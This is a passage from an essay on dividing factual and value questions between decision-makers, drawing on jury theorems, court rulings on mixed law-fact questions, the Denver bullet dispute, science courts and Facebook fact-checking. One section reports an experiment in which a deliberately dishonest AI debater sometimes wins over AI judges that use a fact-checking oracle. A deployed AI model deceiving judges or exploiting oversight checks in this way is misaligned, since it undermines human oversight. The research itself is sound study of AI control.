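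Suppose for now that each premise is either true or false, and that both possibilities are equally likely before anyone gives an opinion. Each group is right 90% of the time about its own premise and 60% of the time about the other's, and all their errors are independent. Given the judgments in the hospital table, each premise has an 86% chance of being true, so there is a 73% chance that both are. The hospital should probably trust the specialists, even though everyone rejects the conclusion. If each group were right 80% of the time about the other's premise, the chance that both premises are true would fall to 48%, and everyone's rejection of the conclusion would deserve more weight.

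These calculations only make sense if each premise has a correct answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls reliance on "correctness facts" the central philosophical commitment of results about the accuracy of group votes. List's accuracy results are explicitly about factual propositions. It is easy to say what it means for a statistician to be right 60% of the time about an error rate, but much harder to say what it means for a patient to be right that often about whether 12 mistakes in 1,000 are acceptable.

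Philosophers disagree about whether value claims can be correct in this way. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, reported in PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, roughly the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, and 26% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. The survey also found that 69% favoured the view that moral judgments express beliefs, which can be true or false, and 21% the view that they express something else, such as attitudes. Even a hospital that accepted moral realism couldn't measure its panel's accuracy.

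Part of List's arithmetic still applies if the panel is treated as a sample of patients' opinions. If 60% of all patients consider the error rate acceptable, a random panel of 25 patients has an 85% chance of reaching the same verdict as the majority, and a panel of 50 has a 92% chance. A larger panel is therefore still useful, but specialising no longer has a clear benefit, since members who spend months studying triage may become less like the patients they are supposed to represent.

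The paradox applies to values as well as facts. In Dietrich and List's model, accepting a proposition can mean either believing it or wanting it to be true. Their second example, adapted from the economist Amartya Sen, concerns two people with their own copies of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd wants to read the book and, if he does, wants Prude to read it too. Prude wants neither of them to read it, but if Lewd did, Prude would want to read it to know what Lewd was being exposed to. If each decides about their own reading, Lewd reads and Prude doesn't, which contradicts their shared wish that Prude should read if Lewd does, even though neither has made a mistake. A hospital that doubts whether values can be true or false therefore can't argue that specialists make the normative verdict more accurate, but it still risks combined verdicts that conflict with what everyone wants.

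### When a few fact-checks make a judge worse

A correct ruling can also mislead the person who uses it. In 2026, an independent researcher tested this with AI judges that could check some of the facts in a debate. The researcher used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them, each with a right and a wrong answer. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a state's economy relative to its rival's. The judge had to combine several facts to answer it.

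Two copies of Llama 3.3, a Meta language model with 70 billion parameters, could read the descriptions. One argued for the right answer and the other for the wrong one, each making three statements. The judge saw only the debate and was either another copy of the same model or a much smaller Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Before deciding, it could ask a separate model, the oracle, whether the description supported particular statements from the debate. The oracle could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

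The researcher generated three debates for each question, 318 in all, and had the judges assess them with different limits on the number of queries. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Queries allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% (39 debates) | Not tested |

Each judge was wrong 7.5 percentage points more often with two queries than with none. The larger judge gave about 30 wrong verdicts instead of 6, an increase very unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller judge's increase is less certain, particularly because the debates came in groups of three about the same question.

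The recovery at 20 queries is weak evidence, because it comes from only 39 debates. If the dishonest debater's true chance of winning were still 5.3%, that many independent debates would include no dishonest wins about 12% of the time. The result also doesn't show that 20 queries are better than none, since the judge was already right 98% of the time without any.

The researcher read debates that a judge had assessed correctly without queries but incorrectly with them. About 60% of these reversals by the larger judge began with a bad answer from the oracle. The judge asked about a true or nearly true statement from the honest debater, and the oracle answered "no". In one case, the judge asked whether the text said that a government had paid a penalty of iron "without dispute". The text said that it had paid but didn't mention whether there had been a dispute, so the oracle should have answered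 "not addressed". Its "no" made the honest debater look unreliable because of two words that didn't affect the argument.

The hospital's verifier could make the same mistake. For example, the supporter might say that doctors reviewed all the system's errors "and had no concerns", when the records show the reviews but not whether the doctors had concerns. If the verifier can only accept or reject, it will reject the whole claim. It needs a third verdict for claims that the records don't cover, and the combining rule needs to include an outcome for that verdict.

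About 80% of the smaller judge's reversals had a different cause. In these cases, the judge asked the oracle about a true but irrelevant statement from the dishonest debater. The oracle correctly confirmed it, and the judge concluded that the dishonest debater had the better case. At the hospital, the supporter might get the verifier to confirm that the system works in nine languages and never takes a break. Neither fact would help the panel decide whether 12 in 1,000 is an acceptable error rate. Under a strict combining rule, facts outside the agreed premises wouldn't count, but a panel that had seen several claims confirmed might still trust the supporter more.

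The experiment used only factual questions, and one judge made the whole decision, so it tested how a judge uses factual rulings, not how factual and value rulings combine. The problem may also be partly an artefact of the setup. Manifund's *Testing failure modes of debate style AI control schemes*, a funding proposal to repeat and extend the work, attributes the oracle's bad answers largely to its design and says the most likely disappointing outcome is that the problem turns out to be an artefact. The proposed experiments would try a better oracle and stronger models. Confirmed but irrelevant facts might mislead a current model less than a small, old one, since the 70B judge already made that error less often.

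In this experiment the judge, not the debaters, chose what to check. This is an important difference from the theory of debate, where a few checks can be enough because an opponent knows where to direct them. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a debate about the result of a computation. Alice writes down the result of every step. Bob either accepts them all or points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs, and the verifier checks only that step. For a computation with a million simple steps, the verifier has to read about 23 bits, of which 20 identify the step Bob chose and three give Alice's result and its two inputs.

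If Bob points to a step that is correct, his challenge fails, so he gains nothing by directing the verifier to a true but irrelevant statement. The judges in the experiment had no such guidance and often used their only query on a claim that did not settle anything. The hospital could let the opponent choose which factual premise the verifier examines, and require the opponent to say in advance how the answer would affect the decision. That would help if the supporter's case depended on a false number, but not if every number were correct and the supporter had given the panel too little reason to accept the linking premise.

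## How do courts divide questions that are part fact and part law?

Courts have for centuries assigned different parts of a case to different people, so they provide the longest record of what happens when labeling a question as fact or law determines who decides it. The record consists of rulings and scholars' arguments about them, and nobody designed it as a test.

The comparison with a two-judge debate is only partial, because questions of law differ from questions of value. A judge ruling on law looks for the answer in statutes and earlier decisions, but the hospital's panel has no statute to consult when deciding whether 12 mistakes in 1,000 is acceptable. The comparison fits best when a law uses a vague word such as "reasonable", because applying it requires a value judgment.

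### Law, fact and the step between them

In a US jury trial, the judge rules on the law and the jury finds the facts. In many other cases, a government agency decides first and a court reviews its decision. The court usually accepts the agency's factual findings if they are reasonable, but decides questions of law for itself. Whether a question is classed as fact or law therefore determines either who decides it or how easily a reviewing court can overrule the first decision.

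Proctor, in *Law and Fact in Administration* (2026), divides applying a law into three steps: finding the rule, establishing what happened, and concluding what follows under the rule. The third step can be automatic. If a law gives extra pay to reservists who serve during a national emergency, a petty officer who did so gets the pay. When the step requires normative judgment, it doesn't fit easily under either "law" or "fact", and lawyers often call it a mixed question of law and fact. A similar question comes up in the hospital debate when everyone knows the error rate but the debaters disagree about whether it counts as "safe".

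One of Proctor's examples concerns an 1875 law that let railroads cut timber on public land "adjacent" to their tracks. In 1897 a federal appeals court left it to a jury to decide whether land 25 miles away was adjacent. In 1904 the Supreme Court ruled, as a matter of law, that land more than 20 miles away was not. The Court observed that it is hard to say when twilight becomes night but easy to tell noon from midnight. Proctor takes this to mean that judges can settle obvious cases themselves but need a jury for closer ones. The hospital could treat "safe" in the same way, rejecting a system that ranks half of all patients too low without asking a panel, and leaving closer cases, such as 12 in 1,000, to the panel.

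Mixed questions are also hard to label because a rule can become more and more specific until it describes a single case. The US tax authority's guidance on who counts as an employee gives the example of Donna Lee, who sells cars for Bob Blue six days a week under a sales manager's supervision, and concludes that she is his employee. This is a statement of law when it appears in guidance, but in a dispute about a real Donna with the same job, the same words would be a conclusion about her case. Proctor cites Supreme Court opinions that treated employee status as a question of fact in 1932, a question of law in 1947 and a mixed question in 2024.

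### Do death threats amount to persecution?

The US Supreme Court's *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* (2026) concerned a family who fled El Salvador and applied for asylum. In 2016 a hitman shot two of Douglas Urias-Orellana's half-brothers and vowed to kill the whole family. The family moved several times, but men kept finding Urias-Orellana, demanding money and threatening to leave him like his brothers. According to Oyez's summary of the case, masked men also threatened him at gunpoint, and attackers once struck him three times in the chest.

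To qualify for asylum, Urias-Orellana had to show past persecution or a well-founded fear of future persecution. The immigration judge believed his account but decided it showed neither. Under the local appeals court's rule, death threats count as past persecution only if they are menacing enough to cause "significant actual suffering or harm". Urias-Orellana had no medical or psychological report of such harm. The judge also thought Urias-Orellana could avoid future danger by staying away from his home town. The Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews immigration judges' decisions, agreed.

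In court, nobody disputed what had happened. The family didn't challenge the rule about threats but argued that the threats met it. Under federal law, courts must accept the agency's "findings of fact" unless any reasonable decision-maker would have to reach the opposite conclusion. If this protection extended beyond the events to the agency's view of what counts as persecution, the family would almost certainly lose. Otherwise, a court could decide for itself whether the events amounted to persecution.

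To see how much the standard of review mattered, suppose 70% of reasonable judges would call the threats persecution. If a randomly chosen reasonable judge reviewed the case afresh, the family would have a 70% chance of winning. Under the deferential standard they would have no chance, because the other 30% are reasonable judges who agree with the agency.

Appeals courts had split over the issue. Five applied the deferential standard to the whole determination, while six deferred on the facts and decided the legal part afresh. The Supreme Court noted that even those six had sometimes carelessly deferred on the legal part too.

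On 4 March 2026, all nine justices ruled that courts must defer to the agency's whole determination. The family had argued that deciding what counts as persecution takes more than finding facts, and the Court agreed. But it concluded that Congress had meant the agency's answer to receive deference anyway, for three reasons:

- In a 1992 case, the Court had deferred to the agency's whole decision about a Guatemalan man who feared retaliation for refusing to join a guerrilla group.
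- In 1996 Congress rewrote the rules on court review in words close to those of the 1992 ruling, and most of its other changes gave courts less power.
- Decisions about refugees depend mainly on facts about what a person went through, including whether that person is telling the truth.

The Court called "persecution" a mixed question and asked whom Congress had wanted to answer it, so it never had to decide whether the question was factual or legal.

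In 2020 and 2024, the Court had held that applying a legal standard to settled facts is a "question of law" under another part of the same statute, which controls whether courts can review certain decisions. In 2026 it saw no conflict with those rulings, because a question can count as law when deciding whether a court may review it, and the reviewing court can still defer to the earlier answer. Proctor describes the 2024 case, which was about whether deporting a man would cause "exceptional and extremely unusual hardship". The Court called that a question of law, but considered it so factual that the lower court had to defer to the immigration judge's answer.

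### Who gains from the ruling

Valdez (2026), in *Unanimous Supreme Court Deals Yet Another Blow to Noncitizens' Access to Judicial Review*, objects that the 1992 case was about why the guerrillas might harm the man, whereas the 2026 case was about whether the harm was severe enough. A persecutor's motive is a fact about the persecutor's mind, but learning more about El Salvador would not settle how menacing a threat must be to count as persecution. If Valdez is right, the precedent is weaker evidence of what Congress wanted, though the Court's point about the other changes in 1996 would still stand.

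In *Unanimous SCOTUS Opinion Streamlines Review of Asylum Decisions*, Arthur (2026), writing for a group that favours lower immigration, welcomes the ruling as a restraint on activist judges. Both commentators treat the standard of review as a question of who has power over asylum cases.

An agency can also treat similar questions differently when it is the reviewer than when it is under review. The Regulatory Review's *Expanded Deference, Diminished Review, Relief Restricted* describes a decision by the Board of Immigration Appeals two months after the ruling. An immigration judge had granted a transgender woman from Jamaica protection against torture, and the government appealed. The board deferred to the judge's findings about how others would probably mistreat her, but decided for itself whether that mistreatment would be torture, and overturned the grant. The board may have been entitled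 to do so, because the Supreme Court's ruling covers how courts review the board, not how the board reviews immigration judges. In both situations, however, the board's answer to the mixed question prevailed.

The wording of a challenge may still change how closely a court reviews a case. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the rule about "significant actual suffering or harm" was correct, because the family hadn't challenged it. The government's lawyers accepted that courts decide purely legal questions like this afresh. Another family with the same history could therefore argue that the rule itself is wrong, and a court might review that argument without deference. A debater who rewords a claim to reach a different judge is using much the same tactic.

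### Do the labels describe questions or assign them?

Pardo and Allen, in *The Myth of the Law-Fact Distinction* (2003), argue that questions of law and questions of fact do not differ in kind. On their view, the labels are based on a practical decision about who should have authority. They say three things influence that decision: the relationship between judge and jury, conventions about what the words "law" and "fact" mean, and whether a matter is general or specific to one situation.

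*Urias-Orellana* fits this account fairly well. The rule about death threats applies to many asylum seekers, and the government agreed that courts should examine such rules afresh. Whether this family's threats met the rule was specific to them, and the courts deferred to the agency's answer. The Court also reached its result by asking who should decide. But one of its reasons was that refugee cases are mostly about facts, so the nature of the question still had some influence on who answered it.

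If Pardo and Allen's view also holds for facts and values, the router in the two-judge protocol can't use the labels "fact" and "value" to choose a judge, because those labels only record which judge was chosen.

*Questions of Fact in the Practice of Law* (2004), a reply to a companion article by Pardo and Allen, accepts their argument as general theory but says it fails to explain why judges use the two labels so consistently. It proposes that judges treat a question as factual when answering it means inferring from evidence what happened in the events under dispute, and treat every other question as legal. This gives a router a definite criterion. Whether a clerk typed the wrong blood pressure is a question of fact under this test, while whether the clerk was careless, once everyone knows what the clerk did, looks like a question of law. But the test also seems to make the persecution question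 one of law, since nobody disputed the events, and the Supreme Court still told judges to defer.

Sevelin (2019), in *What about the non-legal facts*, complains that asking which decision-maker is better placed doesn't clarify the distinction. Sevelin would divide legal facts from non-legal ones, partly because the difference has consequences only within a legal system. Similarly, whether someone calls "the system is safe" empirical or normative has consequences only within the debate protocol.

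Proctor agrees that the labels are conventions but thinks courts can draw the line in two different ways. Under the formalist approach, "law" covers only what a statute or another authoritative source settles, and whoever finds the facts also decides anything the source leaves open. Under the functionalist approach, courts consider who has more expertise, who answers to the public, and whether the matter needs consistency or flexibility, then label the question to match. Proctor writes that a matter used to go to the court because it was one of law, but now "it is one of law because it is best left to the court".

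Proctor favours the formalist approach, which gives debaters less to argue about but would suit the hospital badly. If the panel had published only the rule that the system must be "safe", the verifier would have to decide everything about what "safe" means, which it can't do. Under the functionalist approach, the panel would decide instead. The weakness of this approach is that the reasons for preferring one decision-maker can change. Proctor notes that American confidence in expert agencies rose while confidence in juries fell, and that both trends could reverse.

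Proctor's examples of the functionalist approach include *Markman v. Westview Instruments*, a 1996 Supreme Court case. The parties disagreed about what "inventory" meant in a patent on a system for tracking clothes at a dry cleaner's. The meaning of a technical term can depend on expert evidence, which juries often weigh, but the Court gave the question to judges, partly because they have more practice at interpreting documents and would interpret the same patent more consistently. Routing questions by competence in this way works best when people agree on what a good answer looks like, as they largely do for the meaning of a document. A hospital could use this method to choose between a statistician and a physician for a factual claim, but not to choose its panel.

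### When lawmakers change the label

People in power can also choose who judges a case based on the verdicts they expect. In *Erlinger v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court's majority wrote that British authorities thought juries in the American colonies found for defendants too often, so they sent more cases to courts where Crown-appointed judges decided alone, and got more of the verdicts they wanted. The US Constitution later guaranteed juries in criminal trials, but in the twentieth century, lawmakers found that they could take a question away from the jury by giving it a different name.

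The Supreme Court's *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000) is the leading case. In 1994 Charles Apprendi fired several shots into the home of a black family who had recently moved into a white neighbourhood. He pleaded guilty to possessing a gun for an unlawful purpose, which carried 5 to 10 years in prison. A separate hate-crime law raised the range to 10 to 20 years if the offender had acted to intimidate people because of their race. Apprendi denied this motive, but the judge found against him and sentenced him to 12 years.

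Both sides accepted that Apprendi's purpose was a factual question, but they disagreed about what type of fact it was. Prosecutors must prove every "element" of a crime to a jury beyond reasonable doubt. New Jersey called racial purpose a "sentencing factor", a term the Court had introduced in 1986 for facts that a judge could find when choosing a sentence, if the judge thought them more likely than not. The label therefore changed both who decided the question and the standard of proof. If the evidence made a racial purpose 70% likely, a judge could add years to the sentence, but a jury following its instructions should find it unproven.

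New Jersey's supreme court had pointed out that if the label were enough, lawmakers could just as easily let judges decide whether a kidnapper had released the victim unharmed. It upheld Apprendi's sentence on other grounds. The US Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four, writing that the relevant question was "one not of form, but of effect". If a fact exposes someone to more punishment than the jury's verdict allows, a jury must find it beyond reasonable doubt, whatever the statute calls it. The Court made an exception for earlier convictions.

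The Supreme Court extended the test in later cases. It applied the test to a state's standard sentencing ranges in *Blakely v. Washington* (2004) and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisprudence of Justice John Paul Stevens*, to the federal sentencing guidelines the following year. In *Alleyne v. United States* (2013), it extended the test to minimum sentences, overruling a 2002 decision, and in *Erlinger* it applied the test to a law on repeat offenders. The table shows what the judge's finding changed in four of the cases.

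| Case | What the judge found | Sentence without the finding | Sentence with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Apprendi* | Purpose of racial intimidation | 5 to 10 years | 10 to 20 years |
| *Blakely* | Deliberate cruelty | At most 53 months | 90 months imposed |
| *Alleyne* | Defendant brandished a gun | At least 5 years | At least 7 years |
| *Erlinger* | Earlier crimes took place on at least three occasions | Up to 10 years | 15 years to life |

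Some of these "facts" would be hard to assign to one judge in a two-judge debate. "Cruelty", for example, is the thick concept that Putnam discusses. In *Erlinger*, the defendant burgled four businesses within days. Whether those burglaries happened on one occasion or several depends on their timing and location, but also on their character and relationship to one another.

The Supreme Court gave these questions to juries mainly on grounds of legitimacy. It described the right to a jury as a power the people had kept for themselves. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson argued in dissent that juries can't handle such fine-grained judgments. The majority replied that juries decide harder questions every day, and that the Constitution had already settled who should decide. The *Apprendi* cases leave questions with juries even if a judge might answer them more efficiently, whereas in *Markman* the Court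 gave a question to judges because they were likely to answer it better.

### How well the test of effect works

The test stopped lawmakers from moving a question from the jury to the judge just by renaming it, but they can still get a similar result in other ways. Judges can weigh facts they find themselves when choosing a sentence within the range the law allows, and *Erlinger* confirms that lawmakers can let them reduce sentences based on such facts. The Court measures a finding's effect against a maximum that lawmakers choose, so a state could set a range of 5 to 20 years for Apprendi's gun offence and let the judge consider racial motives when choosing a sentence within it. The judge's view of Apprendi's motive could then add several years without a jury's agreement.

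In *Erlinger*, the lawyer appointed to defend the sentence tried to widen the exception for earlier convictions. The lawyer argued that a judge who may find that a conviction exists may also find when and where the crime took place. Those facts would often settle whether several crimes happened on different occasions. The Court refused to extend the exception that far, noting that old court records often lack these details and are sometimes wrong about them.

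The test can also apply more widely than people expect. Dissenting in the Supreme Court's *Blakely* case, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor warned that the ruling would lead lawmakers to cut back or abandon sentencing guidelines, undoing 20 years of reform meant to make sentences more uniform. According to a commentary on the Supreme Court news site SCOTUSblog, *Erlinger*, taken literally, could require a jury in virtually every criminal sentencing. The *Erlinger* majority insisted that it had decided only the question about separate occasions.

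A router could use a similar test on a claim such as "the system scores 92 out of 100 on the safety index". It would ask what the hospital could do once the verifier confirmed the score, even if a debater called the score a measurement. If the panel had already approved the index and a pass mark of 90, the verifier could check the score on its own. If the panel had approved neither, confirming the score would in effect decide what risk is acceptable, so the panel should hear the claim.

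The hospital couldn't copy the courts' test exactly, because ordinary facts also affect its decision. Whether the system makes 12 or 20 mistakes in 1,000 may determine whether the hospital adopts it, but patients shouldn't settle that number by vote. Criminal courts don't have this problem because finding facts is the jury's job. The hospital's router would have to determine whether a claim settles a value question that the panel hasn't yet answered, and the debaters could disagree about that too.

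## Has separating facts from values worked in public decisions?

Courts mostly separate fact from law, but some other public decisions have come closer to the two-judge protocol by giving factual questions to one group and value questions to another. This helped settle a dispute about police ammunition in Denver in the 1970s. A national "science court" proposed in the same period was never fully tested. US environmental agencies and Facebook each treated some kinds of question differently from others, and in both cases someone could gain if a question was mislabeled. This evidence comes from case histories rather than experiments, and some of the accounts were written by people who took sides.

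### A new bullet for the Denver police

In 1974 the Denver Police Department decided to replace its round-nosed bullets, which it said too often failed to stop people from shooting back. The chief recommended hollow-point bullets, which flatten on impact. Supporters expected them to stop attackers more reliably, penetrate less and ricochet less. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), minority groups and others replied that they were simply the outlawed "dum-dum" bullets and caused far worse injuries. A proposed *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974) would have banned them. Both sides brought in ballistics experts.

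The psychologists Hammond and Adelman studied the dispute, helped to resolve it, and published their account in *Science* in 1976. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, summarises what they did. They saw that everyone was arguing for or against particular bullets, so policymakers were acting as poor ballistics experts and ballistics experts were making policy. They asked the policymakers what mattered in a bullet and came away with three dimensions:

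- stopping effectiveness, meaning the probability that someone hit in the torso could not return fire
- the probability of serious injury
- the probability of harm to bystanders

Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each dimension. The policymakers were supposed to decide how much each dimension should count, but they couldn't agree, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal weights. If every rating runs from 0 to 100 and a higher number is always better, the calculation is

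score = (stopping effectiveness + avoiding serious injury + safety of bystanders) / 3

The ratings in this table are invented to show how it works.

| Bullet | Stopping effectiveness | Avoiding serious injury | Safety of bystanders | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old bullet | 30 | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Chief's choice | 75 | 25 | 25 | 42 |
| Third bullet | 60 | 65 | 65 | 63 |

The third bullet scores highest under these weights and most others. The chief's choice scores higher only if stopping effectiveness gets more than about 73% of the total weight.

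In Denver, the formula also picked a bullet that was more likely than the old one to stop an attacker and less likely to cause serious injury or threaten bystanders. It was also less likely to injure than the bullet the chief had recommended. According to Hammond and Adelman, the City Council and all the other parties accepted it, and the police adopted it.

This was possible because, as the experts' ratings showed, stopping effectiveness depended mostly on the width of the entry wound, while serious injury and harm to bystanders depended mostly on how far the bullet penetrated. A bullet could therefore do well on all three, though the two sides had argued as if one that was better at stopping people had to be deadlier.

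### How much the weights mattered

Hammond and Adelman decided which questions were factual, and there is no record of anyone disputing their decisions. But they also supplied the weights, which were supposed to come from the policymakers. In the two-judge protocol, this would be like the normative judge failing to reach a verdict on the central value question and the people running the procedure supplying one.

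They could do this without much controversy partly because the facts had already ruled out most of the options. Dawes notes that all but eight bullets were inferior to some other bullet when stopping effectiveness and probability of harm were considered together. Any sensible set of weights would have picked one of those eight.

The weights still mattered for choosing among them. Dawes argues that exact weights often make little difference. Suppose two ratings are uncorrelated and on the same scale. One person counts the first rating double and another counts the second double. Their scores still have a correlation of 0.80. More generally, if the correlation between the ratings is *r*, the correlation between the scores is

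(4 + 5*r*) / (5 + 4*r*)

Dawes adds that the result depends on the ratings not being negatively correlated. The ratings of the eight best bullets must have been negatively correlated, because a bullet that was better than another at stopping people had to be worse on harm. If the correlation between the ratings, *r*, is −0.5, the two people's scores have a correlation of only 0.5. At an *r* of −0.9, that falls to about −0.36, so the two people would tend to rank the bullets in opposite orders.

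The list of dimensions also contained a value judgment. The experts' ratings for serious injury and harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so giving all three dimensions equal weight came close to counting harm twice and stopping effectiveness once. In the invented table, the old bullet beats the chief's choice by 50 to 42. Merging the two kinds of harm into one dimension with half the total weight reverses this result, and the chief's choice wins by 50 to 45. The third bullet wins either way, but in a closer contest, whoever wrote the list would have decided the winner by choosing how to divide the dimensions.

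Some people may also have been less satisfied than the published account suggests. In November 1975, Paust, who taught law in Houston, sent the ACLU of Colorado evidence against a "new proposed Denver bullet" (*Letter from Paust to Town RE*, 1975). He calculated that it would transfer 290 foot-pounds of energy to the body, about 3.6 times as much as a normal bullet of that calibre. He didn't identify the bullet, and it may not be the one the formula selected. But he measured injury by energy transferred, whereas the Denver experts' ratings followed penetration. He also described Denver's old bullet as unusually powerful. If he was right, being less harmful than the old bullet was a low standard.

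### The science court

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz first proposed an institution for judging scientific disputes in 1967. A presidential advisory task force developed the idea and published a plan for an experiment in August 1976. The procedure resembled AI debate, with human experts as the debaters:

1. A case manager for each side would submit statements of scientific fact.
2. Judges with scientific training, but no involvement in the disputed field, would make sure that the statements contained no value preferences.
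3. The case managers would accept or challenge each other's statements.
4. Experts would argue over the challenged statements in a public hearing, under a neutral referee.
5. The court would publish the statements that both sides accepted and its opinions on the others. It would also say where knowledge was insufficient and suggest further research.

The science court would not make or recommend policy. Kantrowitz (1977), in *Science Court Experiment*, presented the court's findings as a way for non-scientists to make informed decisions. Elected officials would therefore have acted as the normative judge.

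The second step also made the empirical judge the router. If a case manager submitted "the system is safe", the scientists who ruled on error rates would decide whether the claim was factual enough for them to hear. They would be good at spotting hidden assumptions in a statistic, but they would also be setting the limits of their own authority. A scientist who regularly works with a safety index may no longer notice the value judgments in it.

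Nobody ever ran a full-scale test of the science court. Minnesota tried the concept in a power line dispute in the late 1970s, but the national experiment didn't go ahead. Opponents said the court was unworkable, and that if it did work it would interfere with both science and politics. The proposal also had too little political support. Its failure is therefore better evidence of whether institutions wanted such a court than of how accurate the court's rulings would have been.

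Cranor (1993), in *Science Courts, Evidentiary Procedures and Mixed Science-Policy Decisions*, argues that Kantrowitz's method fails for chemicals that may cause cancer, although Cranor accepts that facts and values can be separated in many disputes and shares several of Kantrowitz's aims, such as stopping politicians from hiding behind scientists. If each side's scientists listed only what they could agree on, they might agree on how many rats developed tumours at each dose, though even that could be controversial. They would probably not agree on how dangerous a low dose is to people, which is what a regulator needs to know. To estimate that danger from the rat data, they would have to decide how to weigh studies that found an effect against studies that didn't, and whether it matters that the rats ate the chemical while workers breathe it. A report without these judgments would be of little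 use to anyone outside a small group of experts.

A court would also favour manufacturers if it applied the usual research standards and reported "not established" whenever the evidence fell short of them. Cranor points out that those standards guard mainly against false positives, whereas public health agencies worry more about missing a real danger.

Choosing which questions the court investigates also involves values. According to Cranor, Kantrowitz originally had large questions in mind, such as whether supersonic airliners would harm the ozone layer. That question is factual, but people living near an airport may care more about noise. If the court investigates only the ozone layer and finds no harm, officials will have a scientific ruling in favour of the aircraft and no comparable ruling on the noise. Another of the large questions Cranor mentions, how rapidly to reduce emissions from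 cars, is a question of values because it depends on how much people should pay for cleaner air.

*Science Court Proposal in Retrospect* (Banks, 1980) describes the task of a science court as resolving disagreements among experts about the relevant facts and how to interpret them. Including interpretation makes the court more useful but also makes it harder for the judges to keep values out.

### Policy choices presented as science

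Wagner (1995), in *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation*, argues that US agencies routinely exaggerated the role of science in setting limits on toxic substances, and so avoided having to answer for the policy choices behind those limits. Kantrowitz had hoped to prevent this practice, which Wagner calls the science charade.

Setting such a limit has two steps. The agency first turns a vague legal phrase such as "unreasonable risk" into a target, for example that the substance should harm no more than one person in a million. This is openly a policy choice. The agency then works out what concentration would meet the target. This second step is less scientific than it looks, because experiments can show how many laboratory mice develop nasal tumours after breathing a lot of formaldehyde, but not what a tiny amount does to people. Wagner borrows the physicist Alvin Weinberg's term "trans-science"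 for questions like this, which people can ask of science but science can't answer.

Suppose, for example, that a dose of 100 units causes tumours in 10% of mice, and an agency assumes that people respond as mice do. If risk is proportional to dose, the dose with a one-in-a-million risk is 0.001 units. If risk is proportional to the square of the dose, it is about 0.32 units, more than 300 times higher. Both curves fit the one experimental result perfectly. If the agency chooses the first curve because it would rather set the limit too low than too high, it has made a policy decision, and announcing only that "science shows the safe level is 0.001" presents that decision as a scientific finding.

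The agency decides whether to label a choice scientific, and it benefits from doing so. Wagner describes several overlapping incentives. Politicians and interest groups find a technical decision harder to attack, the public is less likely to take part, and many laws require standards based on science. Courts add another incentive, because the Supreme Court, in a nuclear waste case, told judges to defer most when an agency decides matters at the "frontiers of science". An agency that expects a lawsuit therefore has a reason to describe its decision in those terms. The standard of review raised the stakes in the asylum cases in a similar way.

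Wagner distinguishes unintentional charades from intentional and premeditated ones. In an unintentional charade, an agency scientist may use the same curve for years without thinking of it as a choice.

Wagner believes the charade helps explain why regulation was so slow. By 1987, agencies had issued less than 15% of the standards needed under laws that required a scientific basis. They issued standards based on what the best available technology could achieve about three times as fast. These figures don't isolate the effect of the charade, because technology-based standards also avoid the scientific questions, which would take time to answer even if agencies were candid.

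Even people who disagreed with regulators for other reasons accepted the idea. In *The Reverse Science Charade*, Conrad (2003) calls the thesis that agencies misuse science "fundamentally correct in many cases". Conrad was a lawyer for the American Chemistry Council, whose members make the substances that agencies regulate, so his agreement is less surprising than an agency's would have been.

The label often goes unchallenged because, as Wagner points out, usually only experts can see where the science stops. AI debate might do better, because an opponent that knows as much as the supporter could point out that the data fit two curves and explain to the judge what the choice between them means for patients or workers. But an opponent also has a reason to exaggerate doubt. *The Perils of Relying on Interested Parties to Evaluate Scientific Quality* (Wagner, 2005) argues that when interest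 groups fight over the quality of research, they pick sound science apart and further blur the line between science and policy. Courts and agencies sometimes lack the expertise to tell which criticisms are serious, and a weak judge listening to two strong debaters would have a similar problem.

### When "opinion" means no check at all

An agency gains by calling a policy choice scientific. On Facebook, the advantage lay in the opposite direction.

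Facebook used outside organisations to check posts but exempted opinion. It showed false posts lower in people's feeds and warned anyone who tried to share one. According to a news report preserved by News Sniffer, a site that tracks changes to news articles, the fact-checkers could choose among eight content warnings, but Facebook decided what counted as opinion.

In August 2019 the *Washington Examiner* published "The great failure of the climate models", by Patrick Michaels and Caleb Rossiter. Both belonged to the CO2 Coalition, a group that argues against alarm over rising carbon dioxide. According to Popular Information's *Facebook creates fact-checking exemption for climate deniers*, Michaels and Rossiter wrote that climate models had predicted far more warming than had occurred. Five scientists reviewed the column for Science Feedback, one of Facebook's fact-checking partners, which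 rated it false. The Japan Times (2021) reports that the scientists found the column "highly misleading" because of "false factual assertions". The rating stopped the CO2 Coalition from advertising on Facebook.

Michaels and Rossiter wrote to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 10 September. White (2019), writing for a conservative news service, quotes their complaint that the review was full of errors and "simple differences of opinion". Facebook removed the rating later that month. The liberal campaign group Media Matters gives the same sequence of events in *Facebook must close loophole that allows the viral spread of climate disinformation*. The Coalition said that a "conservative" employee had stepped in, according to E&E News' *How CO2 boosters’ op-ed slipped by Facebook fact-checkers*. Scientific American's *Climate Denial Spreads on Facebook as Scientists Face Restrictions*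 points out that the new label let the group advertise again.

The column mixed factual claims with value judgments. The claim that models had predicted too much warming is empirical, because anyone can compare their past predictions with later temperatures. Whether the models were a "great failure" depends partly on how accurate a useful model has to be. The column's writers could also reasonably call some of the reviewers' objections matters of judgment, such as which temperature records are most suitable. But Facebook had one label for the whole column, so changing it removed every claim from review, including the checkable claim about past predictions.

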